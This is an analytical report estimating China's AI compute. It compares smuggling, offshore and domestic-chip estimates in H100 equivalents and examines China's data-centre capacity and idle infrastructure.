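Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute from Chinese chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine smaller suppliers had sold about 1.2 million chips, but these add only 204,000 H100e, an average of 0.17 per chip. Alibaba's chip company T-Head is the largest of the nine, with 470,000 chips. Several of these sales figures stop at June 2025, and ChinaTalk omitted a few companies that publish no specifications, so this part of the count is probably somewhat low.

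The figure for Huawei may also be low. Cottier and Bye later estimated that 907,000 910Cs had been sold by the end of March 2026. Using their estimate would add about 200,000 H100e and bring the total for Chinese chips to 1.1 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range. However, some of those 910Cs were probably sold after the period ChinaTalk's data covers.

### Simulating the number of smuggled chips

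Analysts have no sales records for smuggled chips, so they have to estimate the number. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e consists of 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. The 2024 figure comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips that year, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumed that nearly all of these were H100s and H200s and counted each as one H100e. Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third were older A100s, which would reduce the 2024 figure to 103,000 H100e.

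Both years' figures come from Monte Carlo simulation, a way of calculating with several uncertain numbers at once. The analyst gives each input a range and decides how likely each value in it is. A computer then picks a random value for every input, calculates the total and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). Half the results lie above the median, and the middle 90 per cent form the 90 per cent range.

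The two main inputs to the CNAS estimate are the number of sellers in China, which Grunewald and Fist put at 38 to 150, and the average number of chips each sells in a year, which they put at 204 to 12,000. One draw from these ranges might produce 50 sellers with 3,000 chips each, or 150,000 chips, and the next 120 sellers with 600 each, or 72,000. Draws in which both inputs are very high are rare, but they produce very large totals, so the estimate's range extends much further above the median than below it.

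A single court case in March 2026 raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment on 19 March that accuses three people connected to the American server maker Super Micro of conspiring to ship $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk responded by raising the minimum amount of smuggling in its simulation, which removed the lowest values.

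Raising the minimum was reasonable, since a case this large makes very low totals unlikely if the allegations are true. But the size of the change shows how much the result depends on which cases happen to be public. It also suggests that the 2025 range is too narrow. The upper end of that range is only about three times the lower end, compared with 45 times for 2024, and the evidence hardly improved that much between the two years.

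### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total smuggled by the end of 2025 higher, at a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two separate ways, one based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain and the other on chips sold in China.

For the supply end, it collected alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations:

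smuggled compute = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The allegations add up to 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would come to about 111,000 H100e. No court has established that they went to China, and Epoch AI's simulation allows for the possibility that none did. The Super Micro indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, although prosecutors allege that most of the rest went there too.

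The estimate of smuggled compute depends more on the share of smuggling that is detected than on any single case. Epoch AI's median for that share is 25 per cent, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60. If 200,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total would be 2 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 250,000 at 80. There is little evidence for choosing one of these totals over the other. Epoch AI's median for this method is about 530,000 H100e.

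Epoch AI also estimated smuggling from sales within China, extending a CNAS calculation based on the number of sellers and how much they sell. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them, and one vendor described an order for 2,000 chips. The Financial Times traced over $1 billion of chips smuggled in the roughly three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI assumes that around 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom journalists could find. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

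Epoch AI then averaged the random draws from both methods, giving the supply side more weight. This narrows the range because a high draw from one method often meets a low draw from the other. The narrowing is justified only to the extent that the two methods rest on separate evidence, and their evidence partly overlaps. Some of the servers on sale in the Financial Times investigation were made by Super Micro and may be the ones in the indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

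ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree more about the type of chips than about the number. Epoch AI's median is 466,000 chips, about a quarter more than ChinaTalk's 378,000, but its total in H100e is almost 50% higher. This is because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which counts as 2.5 H100e. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market, which supports Epoch AI's assumption.

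### The trade gap with Malaysia

Customs statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on sellers or informants. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggled chips can appear in Chinese statistics because selling them isn't illegal in China, even though exporting them breaks American rules. The importer can therefore declare them openly, while the exporter has good reason to mislabel them. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). They had seized 72 more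 in June. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips since 2025, and the servers had none. Officials said the October shipment was bound for another Asian country but didn't name it.

There are several innocent explanations for at least part of the gap:

- Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they are sending them. If a Malaysian factory ships a server to Singapore or Hong Kong and a trader sends it on to China, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records no export to China.
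- Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in a country's export figures.
- The two customs services may classify the same machine differently. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the main customs heading for computers covers everything from laptops to AI servers.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, and export values don't. This could explain a few per cent of the gap.

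The difference between origin and destination could matter because Malaysia makes many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor, the state next to Singapore, since 2023, and that Super Micro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Factories like these can legally ship ordinary servers to China.

The price per server would help to distinguish between the explanations. The 30 seized servers were worth about $407,000 each, many times the price of an ordinary server, so a gap made up of a few thousand very expensive machines would point to AI chips. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Adding this figure to the median could count the same chips twice, since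 they may already be in the other estimates.

### Offshore compute

More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total is outside China. ChinaTalk began with clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad. The largest is a ByteDance project in Johor with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk then added projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and used tenders and press reports to estimate ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It multiplied the result to allow for clusters that nobody has reported.

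That multiplier is a guess, because none of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a theoretical limit, calculated from the compute left after American AI companies have rented theirs. If press reports are accurate, the true figure is probably near the lower one, according to the article. With 670,000 H100e offshore, ChinaTalk's total would be about 2.5 million. Its follow-up, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, gives a range of 2.5 to 2.8 million.

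ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. A reader commented that the delay hardly matters and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The objection is convincing, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the same site. Engineers in Beijing need only send instructions and training data and collect the results. The offshore clusters may even be better suited to training than much of the equipment in China, since they include Nvidia's newest chips.

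Chips rented abroad are less secure than chips in China. A cloud company can end a contract, and the American licensing rule of November 2026 could delay new chips. Lenders had already become cautious. Executives cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) said banks had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia by mid-November.

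### Working back from demand

A day after its chip count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different analyst, who worked out how many chips China would need to train and run its AI models. The result was also about 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts did not share their figures until both had finished.

The demand-side calculation begins with the compute needed to answer users. Chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds and surveillance would together need about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. About 300 million casual users, who might occasionally ask for a translation, need only 1,000 H100e between them, while business customers need 50,000. The business figure assumes that demand from Chinese businesses is 40 per cent of American demand. ChinaTalk is least confident in its figure of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

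Training is estimated from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. ChinaTalk raised this by half, on the assumption that Chinese developers understate their computing needs, and then estimated how many such runs the country's large and small developers carry out. This came to 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip works for four months of the year at 80 per cent, it provides 2,336 hours. The rest is arithmetic:

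chips for answering users = 237,000 ÷ 55% in use = 431,000 H100e

chips for training = 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours = 128,000 H100e

national stock = 558,000 ÷ 20% = 2.8 million H100e

The last step multiplies the number of chips in use by five to get the total stock, because ChinaTalk estimates that only 20 per cent of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. The rest are in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between jobs. ChinaTalk bases the 20 per cent on conversations and on figures that others have proposed. At 10 per cent the stock would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million, so almost any plausible chip count would have agreed with the demand estimate.

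The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include chips that are idle between requests and training chips that stand idle for eight months of the year. If 20 per cent of all chips are working at a given moment, the calculation should divide only the working chips by 0.2. There are 271,000 of these, made up of 237,000 serving users and an average of about 34,000 used for training, which implies a stock of only 1.4 million. To get back to 2.8 million, the share at work would have to be just under 10 per cent, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

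So the close agreement between the two estimates is mostly luck. The demand-side estimate makes it unlikely that China has only a few hundred thousand H100e, but the sales data had already ruled that out.

### Four shares of world compute

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things.

| China's share | What the estimate counts | Smuggled chips | Offshore compute |
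|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips from leading designers that Chinese customers own (Epoch AI, April 2026) | No | No rented chips |
| About 10% | Compute that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips (Epoch AI, October 2026) | Where trade records reveal them | No |
| About an eighth | All chips that Chinese companies can use (ChinaTalk, April 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| About 15% | Performance of known AI supercomputers in China (Pilz and colleagues, early 2025) | If they are in a known system | No |

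The lowest share comes from the ownership data announced in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips roughly reproduce it, with a total of 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 per cent of Epoch AI's world estimate of 20 million. The smaller Chinese suppliers add 1 percentage point and smuggled chips a little over 2, which brings the share inside China to 9 per cent. Offshore compute raises it to 14 per cent, or about a seventh, whereas ChinaTalk gives an eighth. The world total is incomplete because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which leaves out all the other Chinese suppliers.

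The 10 per cent share uses a different method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, launched in October 2026, that combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Taiwanese exports are a good starting point for tracing them. On this measure, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that China has 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number. Since China has 18 per cent of the chips but 10 per cent of the compute, its average chip has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere.

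The customs method doesn't always show where a chip ends up. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia were $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Some of those machines went into Malaysian data centres and some may have continued to China, but Taiwanese records don't distinguish between them.

Pilz and colleagues calculated the 15 per cent from the systems they had found, which covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Their figure is close to ChinaTalk's 14 per cent only by coincidence, because it excludes offshore compute, which makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's figure.

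### The chip count and the official total

Excluding offshore compute, ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100e. The official total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100s at the H100's 16-bit rating. ChinaTalk apparently hadn't used the official figure, since a reader pointed it out in the comments and asked whether it changed the estimate.

The match is useful evidence about the overall size of China's stock. One figure comes from operators' reports to the government and the other mostly from chip sales, yet they differ by little more than a tenth. That would be unlikely if officials had invented most of their total, or if China had several times as many chips as outsiders believed.

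It doesn't confirm the individual components. The official total may leave out many smuggled chips, and without them ChinaTalk's count falls to about 1.36 million H100e, below the official total. Some chips may also have been sold but not yet installed. If the official total counted one data hall twice and left out a hidden cluster, the two errors could cancel out without anyone outside the ministry being able to tell.

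The date of the comparison also narrows the gap between the official total and the chip count. In June 2025 the official total was 788 EFLOPS, or about 800,000 H100s. By then, on ChinaTalk's figures, legal imports and the chips smuggled in 2024 already came to 600,000 H100e, not counting Chinese chips or any smuggled in 2025. A comparison that summer would probably have shown a wide gap.

Epoch AI's figures give a similar subtotal by a different method. Its smuggling study implies about 1.2 million H100e of legal imports and Chinese chips, and adding its 660,000 smuggled H100e gives nearly 1.9 million. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk took much of its sales data from Epoch AI.

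### Huawei's output

Nvidia no longer ships its best permitted chips to China, so growth in the country's compute depends increasingly on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, which matches the company's own expectations as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The 2026 chips would provide about 880,000 H100e, almost as much as all the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count. Nvidia's expected output for the year is 23 million H100e, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output would reach only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

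Memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. These chips usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that Chinese companies have only begun to produce in quantity. The 910C chips that Huawei sold in 2025 relied on HBM from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, and on processor silicon from Taiwan's TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

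Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. Half of the 1.5 million chips are expected to be 950PRs. The chip reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, half the rate of the 910C, so it could make about 23 passes a second on the 70-gigabyte model used earlier as an example, compared with 47 for an H100. Huawei therefore intends it for processing the user's request, which needs more arithmetic and less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. The 950PR is also rated at only about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the number of chips Huawei makes is growing faster than their total compute.

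The official total rose by the equivalent of about a million H100s in the first nine months of 2026. Under the production estimate, Huawei would make about 660,000 H100e in nine months. If the official growth was real, at least a third of it came from other suppliers, from foreign chips or from older equipment that officials had not counted before.

Huawei's 880,000 H100e is based on the chips' rated performance, and Epoch AI expects them to do less in practice because Huawei's software is weaker. DeepSeek's finding that the 910C reaches 60 per cent of an H100's performance gives a rough idea of the shortfall. If DeepSeek was comparing the chips in real use, the 910C's H100e rating is about 28 per cent too high, and the same correction would reduce Huawei's 2026 output to some 690,000 H100e. If it was comparing the 910C with the H100's nominal speed, no correction is needed, because H100s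 fall short of their own rating by about as much. Either way, the result comes from one developer and covers one model of chip. DeepSeek was still running its models mostly on Western chips in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

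## How many gigawatts has China built, and how much stands idle?

China is adding buildings and electricity for AI chips faster than it can get chips to use them. Most recent estimates put its total data centre capacity, for AI and everything else, between 24 and 40 gigawatts. It is harder to find out how much of that stands idle, because "idle" can mean an empty hall, an empty rack, a chip with no work or a chip that works badly, and different people have gathered the evidence for each at different times.

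### The main estimates

SemiAnalysis has the most detailed count. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues put China's completed capacity at just over 24 gigawatts, across more than 1,000 facilities. They expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts by the end of the year, and estimate about 15 gigawatts for Asia outside China. The firm's worldwide dataset, described in *Datacenter Industry Model*, measures IT power, and it built the Chinese dataset to the same standard. The firm sells both datasets to cloud companies, chipmakers and investors, so it gains if customers conclude that free estimates are unreliable.

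Rystad Energy, a research company in Oslo, gives a higher figure of 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects 40 by the end of 2026, with AI and other high-performance computing making up 39 per cent (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*). Rystad doesn't specify whether it means IT power or total facility power. If it means total power, the two firms nearly agree. Steady growth would bring Rystad's figure to about 38 gigawatts in September 2026, which is 25 to 30 gigawatts of IT power at a PUE between 1.5 and 1.25.

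The International Energy Agency (IEA) put China's data centre capacity at 24 gigawatts in 2024 and expects 67 by 2030, according to Caixin Global's *Asia-Pacific Data Centers Are Going to Need a Lot More Power* (2025), which takes the figures from the ratings agency Moody's. Blackridge Research's *China Data Center Market Report (Q1 2026)* (2026) gives about 37 gigawatts for 2025. ABI Research, another seller of market data, gives much lower figures. Its *Active Data Center IT Capacity by Workload* (2026) puts the whole world at 24.4 gigawatts in 2025, and the company estimates that Asia-Pacific has about 30 per cent of world capacity, or roughly 7 gigawatts for China and the rest of the region.

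China's official rack count offers another way to estimate capacity. The National Data Administration reported more than 13.73 million standard racks in operation at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT (2026), which comes to 34 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. Like the official AI total, this count jumped in late 2025, rising by 27 per cent in six months. It had grown by about 21 per cent a year from the end of 2023 to June 2025, close to the rate that Energy Partnership reported for earlier years. The racks added in the second half of 2025 equal 7.2 gigawatts, nearly as much as Rystad expects China to add in all of 2026, so officials had probably begun to count older sites.

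| Estimate | Gigawatts | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | over 24 | September 2026 | Completed IT power at over 1,000 facilities |
| Selvaraju and colleagues | 32 | End of 2025 | Installed capacity, type of power not stated |
| Blackridge Research | about 37 | 2025 | Installed capacity, type of power not stated |
| Official racks at 2.5 kW | about 34 | End of 2025 | All standard racks in operation, full or empty |
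| IEA | 24 | 2024 | Installed capacity |
| ABI Research | about 7 | 2025 | Active IT capacity in all of Asia-Pacific |

Electricity use helps rule out the lowest figure, ABI's. The IEA estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2024 and that China accounted for a quarter of this, according to NS Energy. China's share equals an average draw of almost 12 gigawatts, or about 8 gigawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.5. China's use alone therefore exceeds ABI's figure for the whole region. That figure comes from a forecast for cloud companies and evidently leaves out much of the industry.

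### Where a fifteenfold spread comes from

Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Several smaller differences in method multiply to produce this gap.

Counting announced projects along with finished ones changes the total most. SemiAnalysis leaves out about 20 gigawatts of projects with a delivery date and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. Including them would triple its total to 74 gigawatts. Selvaraju and colleagues report that VNET, Huawei and ByteDance have secured around 10 gigawatts of projects in Ulanqab alone, while VNET's working buildings there have about 0.2 gigawatts.

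Mistaking a data centre's total power for its IT power can overstate the IT figure by up to half. China's average PUE, the ratio of total power to IT power, was 1.5 in 2021, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), a study for an Estonian think tank. Not all IT power reaches the AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* works through a 400-megawatt site where computing hardware gets 360 megawatts, of which the AI chips get 312.

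Which sites a count includes matters almost as much. A list of private landlords and internet companies would miss the third of national capacity that belongs to the state telecom carriers. Small telecom rooms and company halls may explain why the official rack count is about 10 gigawatts higher than SemiAnalysis's total. Pilz and Heim's estimate implies that China has 1,000 to 5,000 sites beyond those SemiAnalysis tracks. If those sites held the extra 10 gigawatts, they would average a plausible 2 to 10 megawatts each.

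Double counting adds less to the total, about 20 per cent if an estimate counts the fifth of the market that ByteDance rents under both ByteDance and its landlords. The age of the figures has a bigger effect, because the official rack count grew by 70 per cent in the two years to the end of 2025.

If all these differences act in the same direction, they multiply to about 14. A new list of announced projects that used total power and counted ByteDance twice would be about 14 times as large as an old count that used IT power and omitted the carriers.

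### What counting announcements does

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) puts China's AI-focused capacity at more than 750 EFLOPS, "well above official targets". Strider sells intelligence drawn from public sources, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American non-profit that works on technological competition with China. They searched for sites made public before March 2025 that Chinese sources describe as intelligent computing or supercomputing centres. They found 207, of which 106 were in operation and 101 had only been announced.

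More than half of the capacity, about 395 EFLOPS, belonged to sites that did not yet exist. The other 350 EFLOPS also included unbuilt capacity, because Strider and SCSP classed a multi-phase project as operational once its first phase was running, but recorded its maximum planned size. A site with 2 EFLOPS running and 18 more planned would count as 20 EFLOPS in operation. Strider and SCSP acknowledge that many sites would take five to ten years to reach full size.

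The other weakness is numerical precision. Strider and SCSP could rarely tell whether a site had reported its performance at 16 or 32 bits, so they added the figures without converting them and compared the sum with a 2025 target of 105 EFLOPS, which is at 32 bits. They assume that switching from 32 to 16 bits doubles the figure, but the official series rose about eightfold when its compilers apparently made the same switch.

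Their total almost equals the official figure for March 2025, 748 EFLOPS at what appears to be 16-bit precision. The official figure covers equipment in use, and the 106 operational sites came to less than half of it, even at their full planned size. The two totals are close by coincidence, because the list exaggerated the capacity of the sites it included but missed many others.

Local targets can distort such a list even more. Hanso found that Zhongwei, a city in the Ningxia region, aims to exceed 800 EFLOPS at 16 bits by 2027, although all of Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. The target is larger than the official national total in June 2025, and Hanso considers it unfeasible.

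### Eastern Data, Western Compute

Zhongwei is one of the places the government picked for Eastern Data, Western Compute. The policy began in February 2022, after earlier national schemes to move water, electricity and gas across the country. It names eight hubs containing ten clusters where companies are meant to build data centres. Four of the hubs surround big cities: Beijing and Tianjin, Shanghai and the Yangtze delta, Guangdong with Hong Kong and Macau, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, are poorer and more remote.

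The plan is to send storage, model training and other jobs that can tolerate a delay to the west, and to keep services that must respond at once near the cities. The west has a cooler climate, cheap land and most of the country's wind and solar power. Officials wanted 60 per cent of all new computing capacity to be in the hubs, and they require new data centres there to get at least 80 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources.

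In *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article for ChinaTalk, Irene and Nick conclude that companies have mostly built data centres on the outskirts of rich eastern cities, with Beijing's demand spilling into Hebei and Shanghai's into Jiangsu and Zhejiang. They dispute the common claim that China has moved its data centres west, citing data that CAICT published in 2025. The ten leading provinces, in order, are Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are among the remote hubs.

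PRC Magazine's *Surging Demand for Data Infrastructure Fuels Real Estate Transformation* (2025) reports that the property company Cushman & Wakefield ranked Beijing second in the world by operating megawatts, after Virginia, and Shanghai seventh. Wood Mackenzie's *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh* forecasts that the eight hubs will hold over 70 per cent of national capacity. The hubs include Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, so such shares do not prove a westward move, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

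But "fake" is too strong. A ranking doesn't show how far apart the provinces are, and Guizhou and Inner Mongolia both rank above Shanghai and Beijing despite having much smaller economies. Inner Mongolia has under 2 per cent of China's people but about 15 per cent of the national computing total, if its official figure of 363 EFLOPS in August 2026 is measured at 16-bit precision. Everlyn and colleagues also see AI demand moving the industry inland, and two of the largest AI campuses that Epoch AI has measured, Horinger and Ulanqab, are in Inner Mongolia. The older stock is still mainly in the east, but a good part of the newest and largest AI capacity is going to the north and west.

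Provincial announcements can't establish the proportions. The end-of-2024 figures that Hanso collected for seven of the eight hubs, excluding Shanghai and its neighbours, add up to 278 EFLOPS, while the official total for all computing in the country was 280 EFLOPS. The local figures must mix numerical precisions, and some may include planned capacity.

The commercial case for building data centres in the west is weaker than planners assumed. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, argued that electricity can make up 70 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. But Irene and Nick cite a ChinaTalk estimate that electricity is only about 5 per cent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site, because chips and construction cost far more. Network connections also reduce the saving. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit per second costs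 about 160,000 yuan ($24,000) a month, and that lines can make up three quarters of the cost of some computing jobs. Data from the Qingyang cluster in Gansu goes west to Lanzhou before turning back towards the eastern cities.

Host regions have gained less than they hoped. Guizhou's economy grew by 7.4 per cent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second slowest of any province, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). Guizhou also has one of the heaviest debt burdens in the country.

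### Four kinds of idleness

Reports of "empty" Chinese data centres combine several different measurements.

| What is idle | Evidence | Who gathered it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished halls without customers' equipment | VNET has 330 MW not yet in use; GDS halls take 12 months to fill | The landlords themselves | Autumn 2026 |
| Racks without servers | 34–41% of racks in use in three western clusters; under 60% nationally | A Beijing industry association; the outlet TMTPost | 2025; 2024 |
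| Installed chips without work | 32% of available chip-hours used | TMTPost | First half of 2024 |
| Busy chips that achieve little | No national figure | Engineers and cloud companies, in the Chinese press | 2024 |

The most recent evidence is on halls. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) reports figures for GDS and VNET from their latest results. An empty hall isn't necessarily surplus, because a tenant may have signed for it and be moving in gradually. For regional comparison, Cushman & Wakefield (2026) put vacancy in rented data centres across Asia-Pacific at 10.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, slightly lower than six months earlier.

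The lowest reported rates of rack use are in the west. The Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association found that the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters used 34 to 41 per cent of their racks, as Hanso reports. Rates elsewhere can be much higher, such as the 76 per cent for the district around Huawei's Horinger campus. A low rate doesn't always mean there is spare capacity. In a hall with 1,000 cabinets and 2.5 megawatts of power, about 245 AI servers would use all the power, and if each had its own cabinet, three quarters of the cabinets would be empty.

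The main figure for chips is in ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, which summarises two long Chinese articles from November 2024. TMTPost estimated that China's intelligent computing centres made 1.7 billion chip-hours available in the first half of that year and that customers used 560 million, about a third. Some 390,000 chips running day and night for six months would provide 1.7 billion chip-hours. That is a small part of the stock, given sales of 2.7 million in 2024 alone. The estimate probably leaves out most of the chips that internet companies run for themselves, which they have the most reason to keep busy.

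Chips that are switched on and rented may still do little useful work. An Lin, who heads a research centre at Alibaba Cloud, described "fake" clusters, with 10,000 chips scattered over several sites, and "pseudo" clusters, with 10,000 chips in one building that can't work together on a single model. TMTPost would count a chip in a pseudo cluster as fully used if someone had rented it. Chinese engineers told reporters that domestic chips were usable but not yet good to use.

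A widely repeated figure, utilisation of less than 5 per cent, covers only general-purpose processors in privately held servers. China's State Information Centre produced it, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), and it appeared in a report on public cloud services. TMTPost also put utilisation of private equipment below 5 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for public clouds. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which sell cloud services, have used the comparison to urge the government to move more computing to the cloud.

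These rates multiply when they apply to the same site. Irene and Nick cite a state newspaper's account of a centre 20 kilometres outside a western city where fewer than half the racks held servers, and those servers were busy less than 30 per cent of the time. The centre therefore used less than 15 per cent of its potential, and it cost over 30 million yuan a year to run.

Electricity use gives a rough national check that doesn't depend on owners' reports. Rystad's growth rates imply that Chinese data centres used about 121 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 14 gigawatts, or 37 per cent of Blackridge's figure of 37 gigawatts for China's capacity. Blackridge puts world capacity at about 137 gigawatts, and IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts world consumption in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 40 per cent of that capacity. China's data centres therefore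 appear about as busy as the world average. The comparison is loose, because Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports estimates of 100 to 200 terawatt-hours for China in 2025, or 31 to 62 per cent of capacity. Servers also draw power while they wait for work, but China would use less electricity than this if its data centres were mostly empty.

### How vacancy and shortage coexist

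While some Chinese data centres stood empty, the head of DeepSeek repeatedly complained that the company was short of compute. Both can be true because a company that needs AI compute can't use most of the vacant space.

Many older halls provide too little power per cabinet for AI servers. Everlyn and colleagues describe the Chinese industry as "built retail-first", for many small customers with ordinary servers. A cabinet wired for 4 or 5 kilowatts can't run one H100 server. Raising the limit means replacing power lines and cooling, so a large tenant may prefer a new building.

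Other halls are in the wrong place or have the wrong equipment. Chatbots and payment systems need quick responses, so vacant space in Gansu doesn't help a Shanghai company that needs more room for them. The Beijing association found that some western sites ran different operating systems and software, and that some jobs written for AI chips ended up at centres with only general-purpose processors. Some western centres mainly store data, which led Chinese analysts to joke about "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

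In 2023 local governments and companies with little experience bought whatever accelerators they could find and installed them in scattered lots of a few hundred or a few thousand. Developers of large models wanted thousands of good chips in one place with fast links, and export controls made such chips scarce. In September 2024 renting an Nvidia chip was cheaper in China than in the United States, according to ChinaTalk, which suggests that China had plenty of chips in small lots but few large, well-run clusters.

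Dozens of companies trained their own large models in 2023, but many had given up by late 2024. This made the surplus worse, because ordinary use of AI had not yet grown enough to replace the lost demand for computing. Technical experts at Chinese technology companies expected the surplus to last until about mid-2025. Most figures on idle chips date from this period of low demand.

### Overbuilt, or filling up?

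Critics blame the vacancies on bad incentives. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that local officials used subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks to attract data centres because construction raised regional output and their own standing. It puts utilisation in some western centres at 20 to 30 per cent. By late 2024, China had nearly 150 working AI computing centres and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Xi Jinping asked party officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

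The planning agency has since stopped approving energy quotas for most data centres outside the eight hubs, and Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment. But the scramble to build continues. In July 2026, Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island (Chen 2026, *Backlash vs boom*).

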